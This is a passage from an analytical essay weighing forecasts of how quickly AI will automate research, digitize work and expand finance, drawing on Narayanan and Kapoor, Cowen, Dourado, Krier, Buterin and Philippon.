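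Their earlier forecasts have shifted considerably. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate later revised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. A large shift three months after that update may be the right response to surprising evidence, but another surprise could shift the forecast again.

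Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reached a similar view a few days later, with somewhat later dates, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

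He cites METR's findings too, but progress in mathematics influenced him most. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI lab mostly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model. He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers knew before 2017 that attention, its central mechanism, was useful, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas might find many more such improvements.

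In a later discussion, Patel added that full automation would bring as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. The first automated researchers would not need to be good at everything, because he expects their discoveries to make later models better at most things.

### Whether AI can do all of the research

The simple model assumes that research effort grows as fast as software efficiency, which is true only if AI does all the work. If humans still had to do a tenth of it, even infinitely fast AI could speed up research at most tenfold. Further gains in efficiency would add AI researchers, but they would be idle while humans did their share. Eth and Davidson point out that humans could concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. That would help but wouldn't restore the feedback loop until AI could do those tasks too.

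Automation is advancing quickly but is far from complete. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Checking results is one task that may slow progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica story about a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. That study concerns software in general, and review may slow AI research less because a lab can often test a new training method by running it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

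Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer for research that aims to improve results on a known measure, but somebody has to choose the measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel responds that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first has guided the basic training of language models for years. It is less clear that researchers could use either to tell whether a model had become a better manager or scientist.

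Even complete automation of AI research might not produce superintelligence quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are not evidence about the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts in every field. Skeptics often expect a delay at this step, because AI may need data from outside AI research that takes time to collect. For instance, better training methods would let a model learn more from each record of a medical trial, but they can't supply records of trials that nobody has run.

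## The argument that AI will mainly digitize work

The digitalization forecast can still be right if AI improves quickly in the lab, as long as the rest of the economy is slow to adopt it. In the forecast, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that lowers the cost of something almost every business uses. Electricity lowered the cost of mechanical power, and AI lowers the cost of processing information.

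*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), lists three characteristics of general-purpose technologies: they spread widely, they lead to many further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. AI appears to have all three, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

Anyone who classes AI as a general-purpose technology has a reason to expect its effects to be delayed. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, argues in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology) that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a large effect because firms first had to reorganize their processes and build up the equipment that made the new technology useful. Factories are the usual example, cited for instance in a conversation about AI adoption published by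 the technology company O'Reilly. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

### What becomes worth reading

Firms ignore a lot of information because it costs more to examine than it is worth. A wholesaler's lawyer might read the contracts with the ten biggest customers but not the other thousand. Once AI makes reading, sorting, drafting, coding and checking cheap, the firm can go through them all. It can also replace paper forms, and the spreadsheet that only one employee understands, with custom software that used to be too expensive to justify. It can then reorganize its employees' work. If software flags every contract that is about to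 renew on bad terms, the sales staff can spend their week renegotiating instead of looking things up.

A clinic with four doctors might have 8,000 patients, some of whom had a worrying test result years ago and never came back. To find them, a nurse would have to read every file. At ten minutes a file, that would take more than 1,300 hours, or about eight months, so the clinic doesn't do it. If a model can read a file for five cents, the whole search costs $400.

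If the search finds 200 patients, someone has to phone them, and those who come in need a doctor, a blood test and a place in the laboratory's queue. The search itself costs little, but it creates more work in these later steps, which cost more.

The clinic also refers patients to specialists. The figures below are invented, but they show why saving a lot of office work can make little difference to the patient.

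| Step in a referral | Before | With AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the visit and the referral | 2 days | Minutes | A doctor reads and signs it |
| Collecting records from other providers | 5 days | 2 days | The other providers have to release them |
| Getting the insurer's approval | 7 days | 4 days | The insurer follows its own procedure |
| Waiting for a scan | 14 days | 14 days | There are only so many scanners |
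| Waiting for the specialist | 21 days | 21 days | There are only so many specialists |

The wait falls from 49 days to 41, about 16 percent. Meanwhile, the clinic's staff might spend half an hour on each referral instead of three hours. This would save the clinic a lot of time, though most patients would hardly notice it.

Some of the remaining steps are deliberately slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that many doctors who use AI use it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. They expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep doctors from handing their decisions to AI. A clinic could still reorganize a good deal within those limits. For example, it could replace routine annual checkups with visits scheduled when a patient's records suggest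 a problem. But insurers would have to agree to pay for those visits, which could take far longer than writing the software.

### Scattered data

The search through 8,000 files would go smoothly only if each patient had one complete file. A real clinic may have a current records system, an older one that it keeps for reference, and a cabinet of faxes. The laboratory may list a patient under her maiden name.

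Older programs mostly needed tidy tables, but a language model can read a scanned letter and recognize "penicillin, bad rash 2009" as an allergy. Messy data is therefore partly a reason to expect AI to change office work, because AI can use records that older programs could not.

Small errors add up, though. If a patient's history is spread over five sources and the model links each one correctly 98 percent of the time, about one history in ten will be missing something or include somebody else's results. A clinic can't treat patients using records with that many errors, so someone has to check the links, preferably someone who knows which of the two record systems to trust.

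Other information is missing because nobody wrote it down. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, quotes their observation that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations." The clinic's receptionist may know that one insurer rejects any form with an abbreviation, and may never have told anyone. Firms also keep valuable knowledge as trade secrets, and privacy rules can stop two hospitals from pooling records that would be far more useful together.

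A system can also perform well on its developer's data and fail on a customer's. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool was a conventional statistical model, so it is poor evidence about how well today's language models would do, but a hospital buying a language model would still want to test it on its own patients.

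This kind of work slows adoption because every organization has to do it separately. A developer can release a model to everyone on the same day, but each clinic has to fit it to its own old database and receptionist. AI companies have noticed this problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes how OpenAI sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to build a system that recommends how much pesticide to use.

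### Narayanan and Kapoor on the stages of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change the economy and society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor.

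*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits change to suit them. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, the example runs from language models to AI code editors, to individuals making simple apps for themselves, to extremely personalized software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is usually the slowest. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

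According to the guide, AI's impacts would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This position is consistent, and it means that AI's achievements in mathematics in 2026 don't refute their view. It also makes the view hard to test without years of data on how people use AI.

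They also argue that there are limits to what digitalization would achieve. Rich economies have already computerized a lot, so the tasks that AI takes over often weren't what was holding up the work. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If two companies are suing each other and both can draft ten times as many motions, neither is better off, and the judge has more to read.

Their position has since changed somewhat. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The 2025 guide explained that they rarely discussed AI improving itself because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They now say they take the possibility seriously and plan to measure progress toward it, although they see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and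 on open-ended ones. They still think the pace will depend more on human and organizational change than on capabilities. Their four summary theses give no timescale, whereas the original essay predicted decades.

Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. Someone who hears that AI will cure most diseases may correctly reply that clinical trials take years. The researchers then want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This makes the slow forecast less certain, because the length of the delay depends partly on what governments and professions choose to do.

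### Cowen on the weakest link

The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic about AI models than most economists, but he still expects slow change. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) gives several reasons, starting with Baumol's cost disease, which is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of spending. Suppose a family spends $100 a month on software and $100 on care for a grandparent. If software becomes 90 percent cheaper and the family buys the same amount, it now spends $10 on software and $100 on care. Halving the price of software again would save only $5. As AI improves the sectors it is good at, the other sectors make up more of the economy, and Cowen thinks much of their work is government or subsidized work that will adopt AI slowly.

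Cowen also expects existing bottlenecks to become more important. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. He expects some workers to dislike AI and avoid it. In an interview quoted in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he said that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you," and named energy, regulation, data and "human stupidity" among those factors.

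The extreme version of this is the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Cowen's example is a basketball team with one bad defender, against whom the other team can keep taking open shots. When people and AI systems work together, the worst performers will soon be the people. A better AI system would then help little, because the people working with it couldn't make use of the improvement.

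Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which he says would make the world very different within a few decades. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy would be about 16 percent larger after thirty years than without AI. That is a lot of money, but a less dramatic change than he suggests.

The O-ring argument complicates Cowen's forecast, because if people are the weakest part of a team, a firm can gain a lot by removing them. He makes an exception for specialized calculations that a machine can do without collaborating with humans, but it is unclear how much work will fall into that category.

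### Dourado on regulated sectors

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asks what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He looks for what holds back each of four large sectors.

In housing, he blames the rules on what people may build. He had expected the internet to break American real estate agents' hold on home sales, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most homes. In energy, building a power line or a geothermal plant on federal land means years of permits and lawsuits. In transportation, he cites the ban on supersonic flight over the United States and official resistance to smaller crews on freight trains. In health, he thinks AI would help most by making drugs cheaper to bring to market, but the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry.

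Media is the exception, since nobody needs a permit to publish. Dourado expected AI to flood it with content, but media accounts for only about 2 percent of world output, so even a revolution there would raise total productivity only slightly.

Dourado's argument is mostly about productivity, and it allows for a lot of digitalization. A utility could automate all its office work and still wait six years for permission to build a power line. Dourado admits he has misjudged technology before. As a teenager, he watched a stuttering clip over a dial-up connection and decided online video would never work.

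Commenters on *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a repost of the essay, discussed whether AI could also clear the legal obstacles. One suggested that models that are good at law might help. Another replied that both sides would use them, and that the law currently favors people who want to stop things. That seems right for permits, since AI can help neighbors write better objections as well as help a developer write a better application. Neither commenter considered that voters might change the rules once they could see how the rules were hurting them, which is roughly what Kapoor and colleagues hope for.

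### If AI can do the integration work

All these arguments compare AI with earlier technologies. The main objection is that AI, unlike a motor, may be able to redesign a factory. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to the job, so nobody has to restructure the job around it. An agent could study the clinic's old database, write the software that links it to the new one, interview the receptionist about the insurers and keep notes on her answers. Agents can already do much of the programming this would take.

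Another version of the objection is that AI companies intend to sell AI workers, and that these are easier to adopt than tools. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* quotes the launch announcement of Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu's startup. The announcement estimates that workers are paid about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. An AI that does a whole job can use the same screens and faxes as the person it replaces, so the employer doesn't need to clean up its data first. Replacing the whole team with AI would also avoid Cowen's O-ring problem.

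*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, goes further, predicting that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough that any list of things it can't do will be irrelevant. *AI is not normal technology* makes a more modest point about Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. It accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show they will resemble the effects of past technologies.

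Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design can't remove them. However good the clinic's AI became, it couldn't add a scanner, make another hospital release its records, or sign a referral unless the law allowed it. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they also expect its effect on growth to come with "long and variable lags."

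It is less clear that AI will have trouble learning a particular job. In 2025, Patel argued that models couldn't replace most office workers because they didn't learn from experience the way employees do, a view Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel has since moved his forecasts much earlier. Also in 2025, Erdil wrote that extending the trend in AI's economic impact would put the full automation of remote work about a decade away, but that he expected the trend to slow. He has since moved his forecast earlier too.

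Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, reports a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public. About 80 percent of each group expected life at the end of 2030 to be much the same as it is now. But they answered in the spring, before the advances that led Patel and the AI Futures Project to move their forecasts earlier.

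The objection is strongest where one firm controls everything it needs to change. A marketing agency or a software company could let agents reorganize its files this year, and if it didn't, it might lose customers to a new competitor with no old files to reorganize. The objection is weaker in medicine or energy, where a newcomer needs the same licenses as everyone else and waits in the same queues. The number of engineers AI companies have to send to each new customer will be an early sign of who is right. If agents can do the integration work, OpenAI should soon no longer need to send engineers to farmers.

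## The argument that AI will expand finance and markets

Once software can read every invoice and contract cheaply, people can also lend, insure and trade based on what it finds. The financial half of the digitalization forecast starts from this possibility. Its supporters include economists, a policy researcher at an AI company and the co-founder of a cryptocurrency, each of whom has worked on a different part of it.

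Most versions of this argument rely on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. A restaurant employs a dishwasher rather than hiring one each evening because comparing prices and agreeing on terms every time would cost more than it saved. These transaction costs affect what a firm does itself and what it buys from others.

AI agents may soon do much of the work behind these costs for very little money. A firm might then buy things it used to make, and strangers might make deals that were not previously worth arranging.

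AI also makes large firms cheaper to run, so Coase's reasoning doesn't imply that firms will shrink. Coase thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger because it helped managers supervise distant branches. A safer prediction is that more of the trades nobody arranges today will take place, whether inside or outside firms.

### A loan too small to make

Suppose a customer owes the small workshop described earlier $2,000, due in 60 days, and the workshop wants the money now. A lender could advance the $2,000 for a $40 fee. The lender pays $16 to borrow the money itself, at 5 percent a year, and expects to lose $10 on average because some customers never pay. That leaves $14 to cover the work of arranging the loan. These figures and those in the table are invented.

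| Work | Today | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the workshop and the lender together | $25 | $0.50 |
| Checking that the invoice is real and the customer usually pays | $40 | $1.50 |
| Agreeing terms and writing the contract | $20 | $0.50 |
| Collecting the money and chasing late payers | $20 | $4.50 |
| Total | $105 | $7 |

Today the lender would lose $91 on the loan, so it doesn't offer it, but with agents it would make $7. The $14 is 0.7 percent of the loan, so at the same rates agents would lower the smallest invoice worth financing from $15,000 to $1,000.

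AI does little to reduce the other $26, which is most of the fee. If interest rates rose by two percentage points, the lender's $7 would be gone. Fraud could also eliminate it, because AI makes convincing fake invoices cheaper to produce. If expected losses doubled to $20, the lender would be $3 short. It could pay for more careful checks, but dishonest borrowers could respond with better forgeries.

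### Agents as buyers and sellers

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how AI agents might change markets. The paper sets superintelligence aside, so its argument fits a world where takeoff is slow or hasn't started. *Will there be a Coasean singularity?*, a short post on Marginal Revolution, a blog Cowen co-writes, calls the paper's idea "AI for markets in everything."

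The economists start with demand, arguing that people will use agents to make better decisions, or to make similar or slightly worse ones with far less effort. They expect agents to catch on first where people already pay human agents or use matching platforms, such as in home sales, job search and freelance work. Someone who buys a house once a decade is at a disadvantage against professionals who trade houses every week, and an agent that draws on millions of past sales could reduce that disadvantage.

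AI agents will probably be good at selling houses before they are good at choosing them. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, some of them hard to put into words. Small misunderstandings about each can together lead an agent to choose the wrong house. Some early evidence suggests that AI helps in the job market. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job seekers did better when an AI interviewed them than when a human did, and another in which automated writing help raised hiring rates.

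On the supply side, much depends on who provides the agent. A person can bring an agent that works across many sites or borrow one from the site where the deal takes place. The economists call the borrowed kind a "bowling-shoe" agent. It is convenient and has detailed information about the site, but it may favor whatever earns the site the most. If the workshop used a bank's agent to look for a loan, it might see one offer instead of ten. Sites can also slow or block outside agents, and some have begun to do so.

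Human agents often charge a percentage of the deal, partly because the best ones are scarce. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so AI agents should be much cheaper, except when extra compute produces a better result. In that case, two companies negotiating a billion-dollar contract might each keep adding compute to outdo the other, and the cost of bargaining would rise with the stakes. If a shortage of chips makes inference compute scarce, large deals will probably get most of it, and the small deals that the financial forecast depends on will be delayed.

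Agents could also make better market rules practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as applicants and employers. Applicants apply to their first choices, and each employer provisionally keeps the best and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choices, and this repeats until none of them has a choice left. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to the match they got. Few job markets use the method because it needs long ranked lists, which people find tedious to write. An agent could rank thousands of employers based on a conversation with an applicant. This would be an improvement, but it wouldn't be financialization, because the method uses no prices.

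### Crowded markets and hidden prices

Cheap agents can also make markets worse. An applicant gains by having an agent send 500 tailored applications, but if everyone does this, employers receive so many similar letters that it becomes harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. Applying takes less work but hiring takes more, so the total could rise or fall.

A common remedy for congestion is to charge for something that used to be free. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, has introduced "pay-per-crawl," which lets site owners charge agents for visiting. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites might charge for each post. More of life would then have a price, as forecast, but the new prices would mostly serve to reduce congestion that agents had caused.

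Firms can also respond by making their prices harder to compare, for example by adding fees late in the purchase or offering discounts that depend on the customer's history. Prices for the same item mostly didn't converge after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected them to do so soon because shoppers could compare sellers in seconds. Better matching can also raise prices, because a buyer who has found exactly the right product is less willing to switch to a cheaper one. The economists conclude that nobody can yet tell whether agents will leave people better off overall.

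### Paying for fumes and noise

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants AI agents to put prices on things that people don't trade. He is concerned with externalities, which are harms that one person's actions impose on others. Ronald Coase argued that people could settle these by private deals if bargaining took little time and money. It rarely does, so governments make general rules, which treat trivial and serious harms alike.

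In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery truck's agent then either pays the family and their neighbors or picks another route. If a woman down the road goes into labor, everyone's agents lower the price so that she can get to the hospital quickly. Residents could bargain in the same way with a developer whose building would block their view, and the building would go up only if it was worth more to the developer than the view was to them.

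A single resident might demand an absurd sum. To address this, Krier proposes that the residents pool their agents. Each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says residents then do best by giving their true minimum, because exaggerating can prevent the deal but can't increase anyone's payment.

This isn't right if everyone has to agree and receives the same amount. Suppose three households would accept $5,000, $5,000 and $20,000, and the developer would pay up to $90,000 in total. The common payment has to satisfy the third household, which gets $20,000 if it tells the truth. If it asks for $28,000, it gets that amount and the deal still goes through. Krier also proposes a tax on the price each owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive, but setting the right tax would itself take a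 lot of information.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation secret, voluntary bargaining can't in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless an outsider subsidizes it. Faster thinking doesn't remove this obstacle, which comes from what people choose to hide, so agents can greatly reduce the cost of bargaining and still leave some worthwhile deals undone.

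Krier also acknowledges that somebody has to decide whether truckers start with a right to pollute or residents start with a right to clean air, and that this decision determines who pays. A poor farmer may sell such a right cheaply because he needs the cash. Krier would therefore settle some questions by equal votes instead of money, subsidize AI agents for the poor, and rely on the state to enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks.

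In a comment on the essay, one reader adds that some friction is useful because the trouble people take shows others something about what they want. A resident who sits through three planning meetings clearly cares about the building, but it is much harder to tell what a resident wants if their agent objects to every building in the city within a second.

Krier's essay is more a proposal than a forecast, and its larger parts would need new property rights and laws. Krier expects people to start with smaller matters, such as the office thermostat or household chores. These seem more likely in the near term, though they would add very little to the financial system.

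### Markets in small questions

People can also trade on information itself. In a prediction market, they buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if a certain event happens. A price of 30 cents then implies about a 30 percent chance of the event. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, calls the wider idea "info finance." In a post that Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes, he proposes starting with a fact that someone wants to know and designing a market to reveal it.

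One such design is the decision market. Suppose a chain of shops is choosing between two sites, A and B, and wants to know which would have higher first-year sales. Traders put the chance that it will pick A at 60 percent. A contract that pays $1 for every million dollars of those sales if the chain picks A, and nothing otherwise, trades at $6. The matching contract for B trades at $4.80. Dividing each price by the chance that the chain picks that site gives expected sales of $10 million at A and $12 million at B. Traders therefore expect higher sales if the chain picks B, although they think it is more likely to pick A. But if the chain would pick B only after a good year, the higher figure may reflect the good year rather than the site.

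Prediction markets now work mainly for big questions, because a skilled trader won't spend days on an analysis to win a few hundred dollars. Buterin thinks AI could make these markets informative even with only $10 of trading, which would allow millions of tiny markets on minor decisions.

*How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* cites a finding that about 3 percent of accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, belong to skilled traders, who have taken more than 30 percent of all gains. This helps the case that AI will expand markets, because the accuracy seems to come from a few well-informed people, whom AI could in principle replace at low cost. It also hurts the case, because it leads to a question the essay raises, which is why not pay the informed traders directly. If a good model can answer a question for a few cents, the chain of shops can ask it without using a market.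 A market is worth the trouble mainly when different agents know different things, or when nobody trusts a single forecaster.

AI also can't remove the cost of tying up money. In the essay's example, a trader expects to make 5 percent on a one-year contract while government debt pays 6 percent. The trader buys the debt instead, so the contract stays mispriced.

Prediction markets have grown rapidly anyway. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, puts trading on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. The brokerage Robinhood brought in $173 million from event contracts, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The share of its event trading outside sports doubled in one quarter to about 30 percent,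 though the soccer World Cup in June probably made the earlier share unusually low.

Most of this trading is gambling. When monthly trading was still in the billions, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81 percent of Kalshi's volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's. The rest included a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Elections, where forecasts might be useful to people who aren't betting, are a small part of the business. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, reports $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, down from $8.5 billion in 2024. The 2026 total is less than 2 percent of what Kalshi alone handled in one quarter. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* raises the possibility that only bettors use the forecasts.

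So people now trade on many more things than they did a few years ago, which is one form of financialization. But this growth is poor evidence for Buterin's forecast, because nothing in these figures suggests that AI caused it, and the money has gone to a few popular questions instead of millions of small ones.

### What computers did to the cost of finance

Finance has used computers heavily for half a century, so its history is a test of how cheap information processing affects it. *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2012) measures the American finance industry's total wages and profits over about 130 years. This income rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1870 to 6 percent in 1930, fell below 4 percent by 1950, then rose again to 5 percent in 1980 and over 8 percent by 2010.

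Philippon then divided this income by the value of the loans, shares, deposits and similar assets that the industry handles for households and other businesses. The result is a unit cost, which has stayed near 2 percent. It costs about two cents a year to create and maintain a dollar of financial assets. The calculation gives a simple formula:

finance's share of GDP = unit cost × (financial assets ÷ GDP)

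At a unit cost of 2 percent of assets, and with assets worth four times GDP, finance takes 8 percent of GDP. If AI halved the unit cost and assets stayed the same, that share would fall to 4 percent. It would rise above 8 percent only if assets grew to more than eight times GDP. People who expect AI to enlarge the finance industry are therefore assuming that cheaper finance will attract many new customers, or that customers won't receive the savings.

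New customers are likely where high costs have kept people out. The workshop is an example, so every dollar the lender earns on its loan is new income for the industry. But almost everyone already has a checking account, so if banks compete and the accounts become cheaper to run, the industry earns less.

Heavier investment in computers went with a larger share of GDP in finance but a smaller one in retail and wholesale trade. Finance's growth is weak support for the forecast because its unit cost didn't fall. Philippon found that it had risen since the mid-1970s, even after allowing for the industry's expansion to poorer households and riskier firms, which cost more to serve. A lot of the growth in these decades came from household debt, which roughly doubled as a share of GDP between 1980 and 2007, mostly through mortgages. Fees for managing investments also grew along with stock prices.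 Neither has much to do with trades that were too small to arrange before computers.

Philippon suspects that increased trading used up the savings from computers. Each trade became cheaper, but people traded so much more that the total cost may not have fallen. Philippon cites an estimate that investors spend 0.67 percent of the value of their shares each year trying to beat the market, which on average they can't do, since one investor's gain is another's loss. Without a cost of about that size, finance would be roughly as efficient as in the past. Philippon calculates that around 2 percent of GDP, or $280 billion a year at the time, was either wasted or hard to account for. The extra trading doesn't seem to have made prices more informative either, since share and bond prices predicted firms' later productivity about as well as they had fifty years before.

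AI could easily repeat this pattern. If one fund buys a better model to predict share prices, its rivals have to buy one too, and none of them ends up ahead. Finance would then grow, and use a lot of inference compute, without doing much more for anyone outside it. This version of the forecast seems better supported than the hopeful one, because something similar has already happened once.

Philippon (2019), in *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion*, reports that the unit cost had begun to fall after the 2008 financial crisis, thanks to technology and competition. But the series ends in 2015 and shows no large drop. The same paper reviews early studies of lenders that work mainly online. These lenders processed mortgage applications about 20 percent faster than others without taking more risk, but one study found that they charged interest rates about 0.15 percentage points higher. Another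 found that the data people leave when they shop online are at least as good as a credit score at predicting whether they will pay.

These studies predate today's language models, but they support the checking step in the workshop example. They also suggest that a lender with more data can infer which applicants belong to a minority, and may then charge two equally reliable people different rates.

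Automated investment advice shows how computers can bring in new customers. A human adviser has to spend time on each client, so serving small savers isn't worthwhile. The software is expensive to write, but each extra client then costs almost nothing, so the provider can accept people with little money. In 2017 the United States had about 200 such services, but they managed only a small share of people's investments.

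The investment firm a16z crypto expects the same to happen across banking. Its *Jevons' Paradox is coming for finance* relies on the idea that when something gets cheaper, people sometimes use so much more of it that total spending on it rises. If compliance checks cost less per customer, banks can afford to serve more customers. The firm invests in companies that would profit from this. Its argument also requires demand to grow faster than costs fall, which is a demanding condition under Philippon's formula.

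### Fees that depend on not paying attention

The opposite forecast is that AI will shrink finance by removing fees that customers pay out of inertia. *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, from a financial technology newsletter, gives the example of credit cards, which brought in $234 billion in the United States in 2024. Borrowers with good credit held about three quarters of the balances carried from month to month, though they could have found cheaper loans. More than one cardholder in five redeemed no rewards all year.

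An agent could move the debt to a cheaper loan, redeem the points and shift spare cash to a better account every night. The newsletter's precedent is from China, where Ant Financial built a money market fund into its payment app in 2013 so that people's idle money could earn more than a bank paid. If many people used agents like this, banks would have to cut their prices or lose business.

*The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* (Gouker and Ramsey, 2026) describes how little customers respond to prices when they act for themselves. In online sports betting, the companies with the best prices have mostly lost to those with better marketing and apps. AI agents would presumably respond more to prices. A bank could still refuse to deal with outside agents, offer its own, or recover the money through a fee that is harder to compare. How much people save therefore depends partly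 on whether the law gives them the right to use their own agents.

Financialization can also happen inside ordinary companies, as when a manufacturer puts spare money into securities instead of machines. Digitalization might reduce this. A company with better information about its own products may find more worthwhile uses for its cash, and one that can borrow quickly against its invoices needs a smaller reserve. But software also makes a portfolio of securities easier to manage. Philippon notes that American companies' cash holdings rose over the thirty years before 2012, when they were also buying a lot of computers. This is only weak evidence because so much else changed in those years, but it doesn't suggest that digitalization had made companies less financial.

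### Finance as the cause of the AI boom

Some people expect a more harmful kind of financialization, in which trade in shares, debts and other claims becomes disconnected from the real economy of goods and services. On this view, most of the income from AI will go to people who own capital. They will spend little of it and buy assets with the rest, so asset prices will rise while ordinary customers have less to spend.

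Financial assets were already growing faster than production before AI. In the United States, they rose from about five times GDP in 1980 to about ten times in 2007. But greater inequality doesn't have to reduce total demand. American inequality has grown mainly because the rich gained faster, not because everyone else's income fell, though housing has become harder to afford. Investment in AI companies also buys real things, including chips and power plants. Financial assets would outgrow production only if those things earned much less than investors expect.

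Several critics on the left reverse the forecast and see AI as a product of financialization instead of a cause. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, calls the surge of investment a response to a crisis in capitalism. The argument starts from Marx's claim that profit ultimately comes from labor, so the rate of profit tends to fall as firms replace workers with machines. Investors who can't find good returns in production then turn to finance and speculation. The historian Giovanni Arrighi saw such a turn as a sign that a leading power, now the United States, was in decline. Timcke thinks AI fits this pattern because it requires vast spending on equipment but few workers, and because its valuations depend on hopes of future profit.

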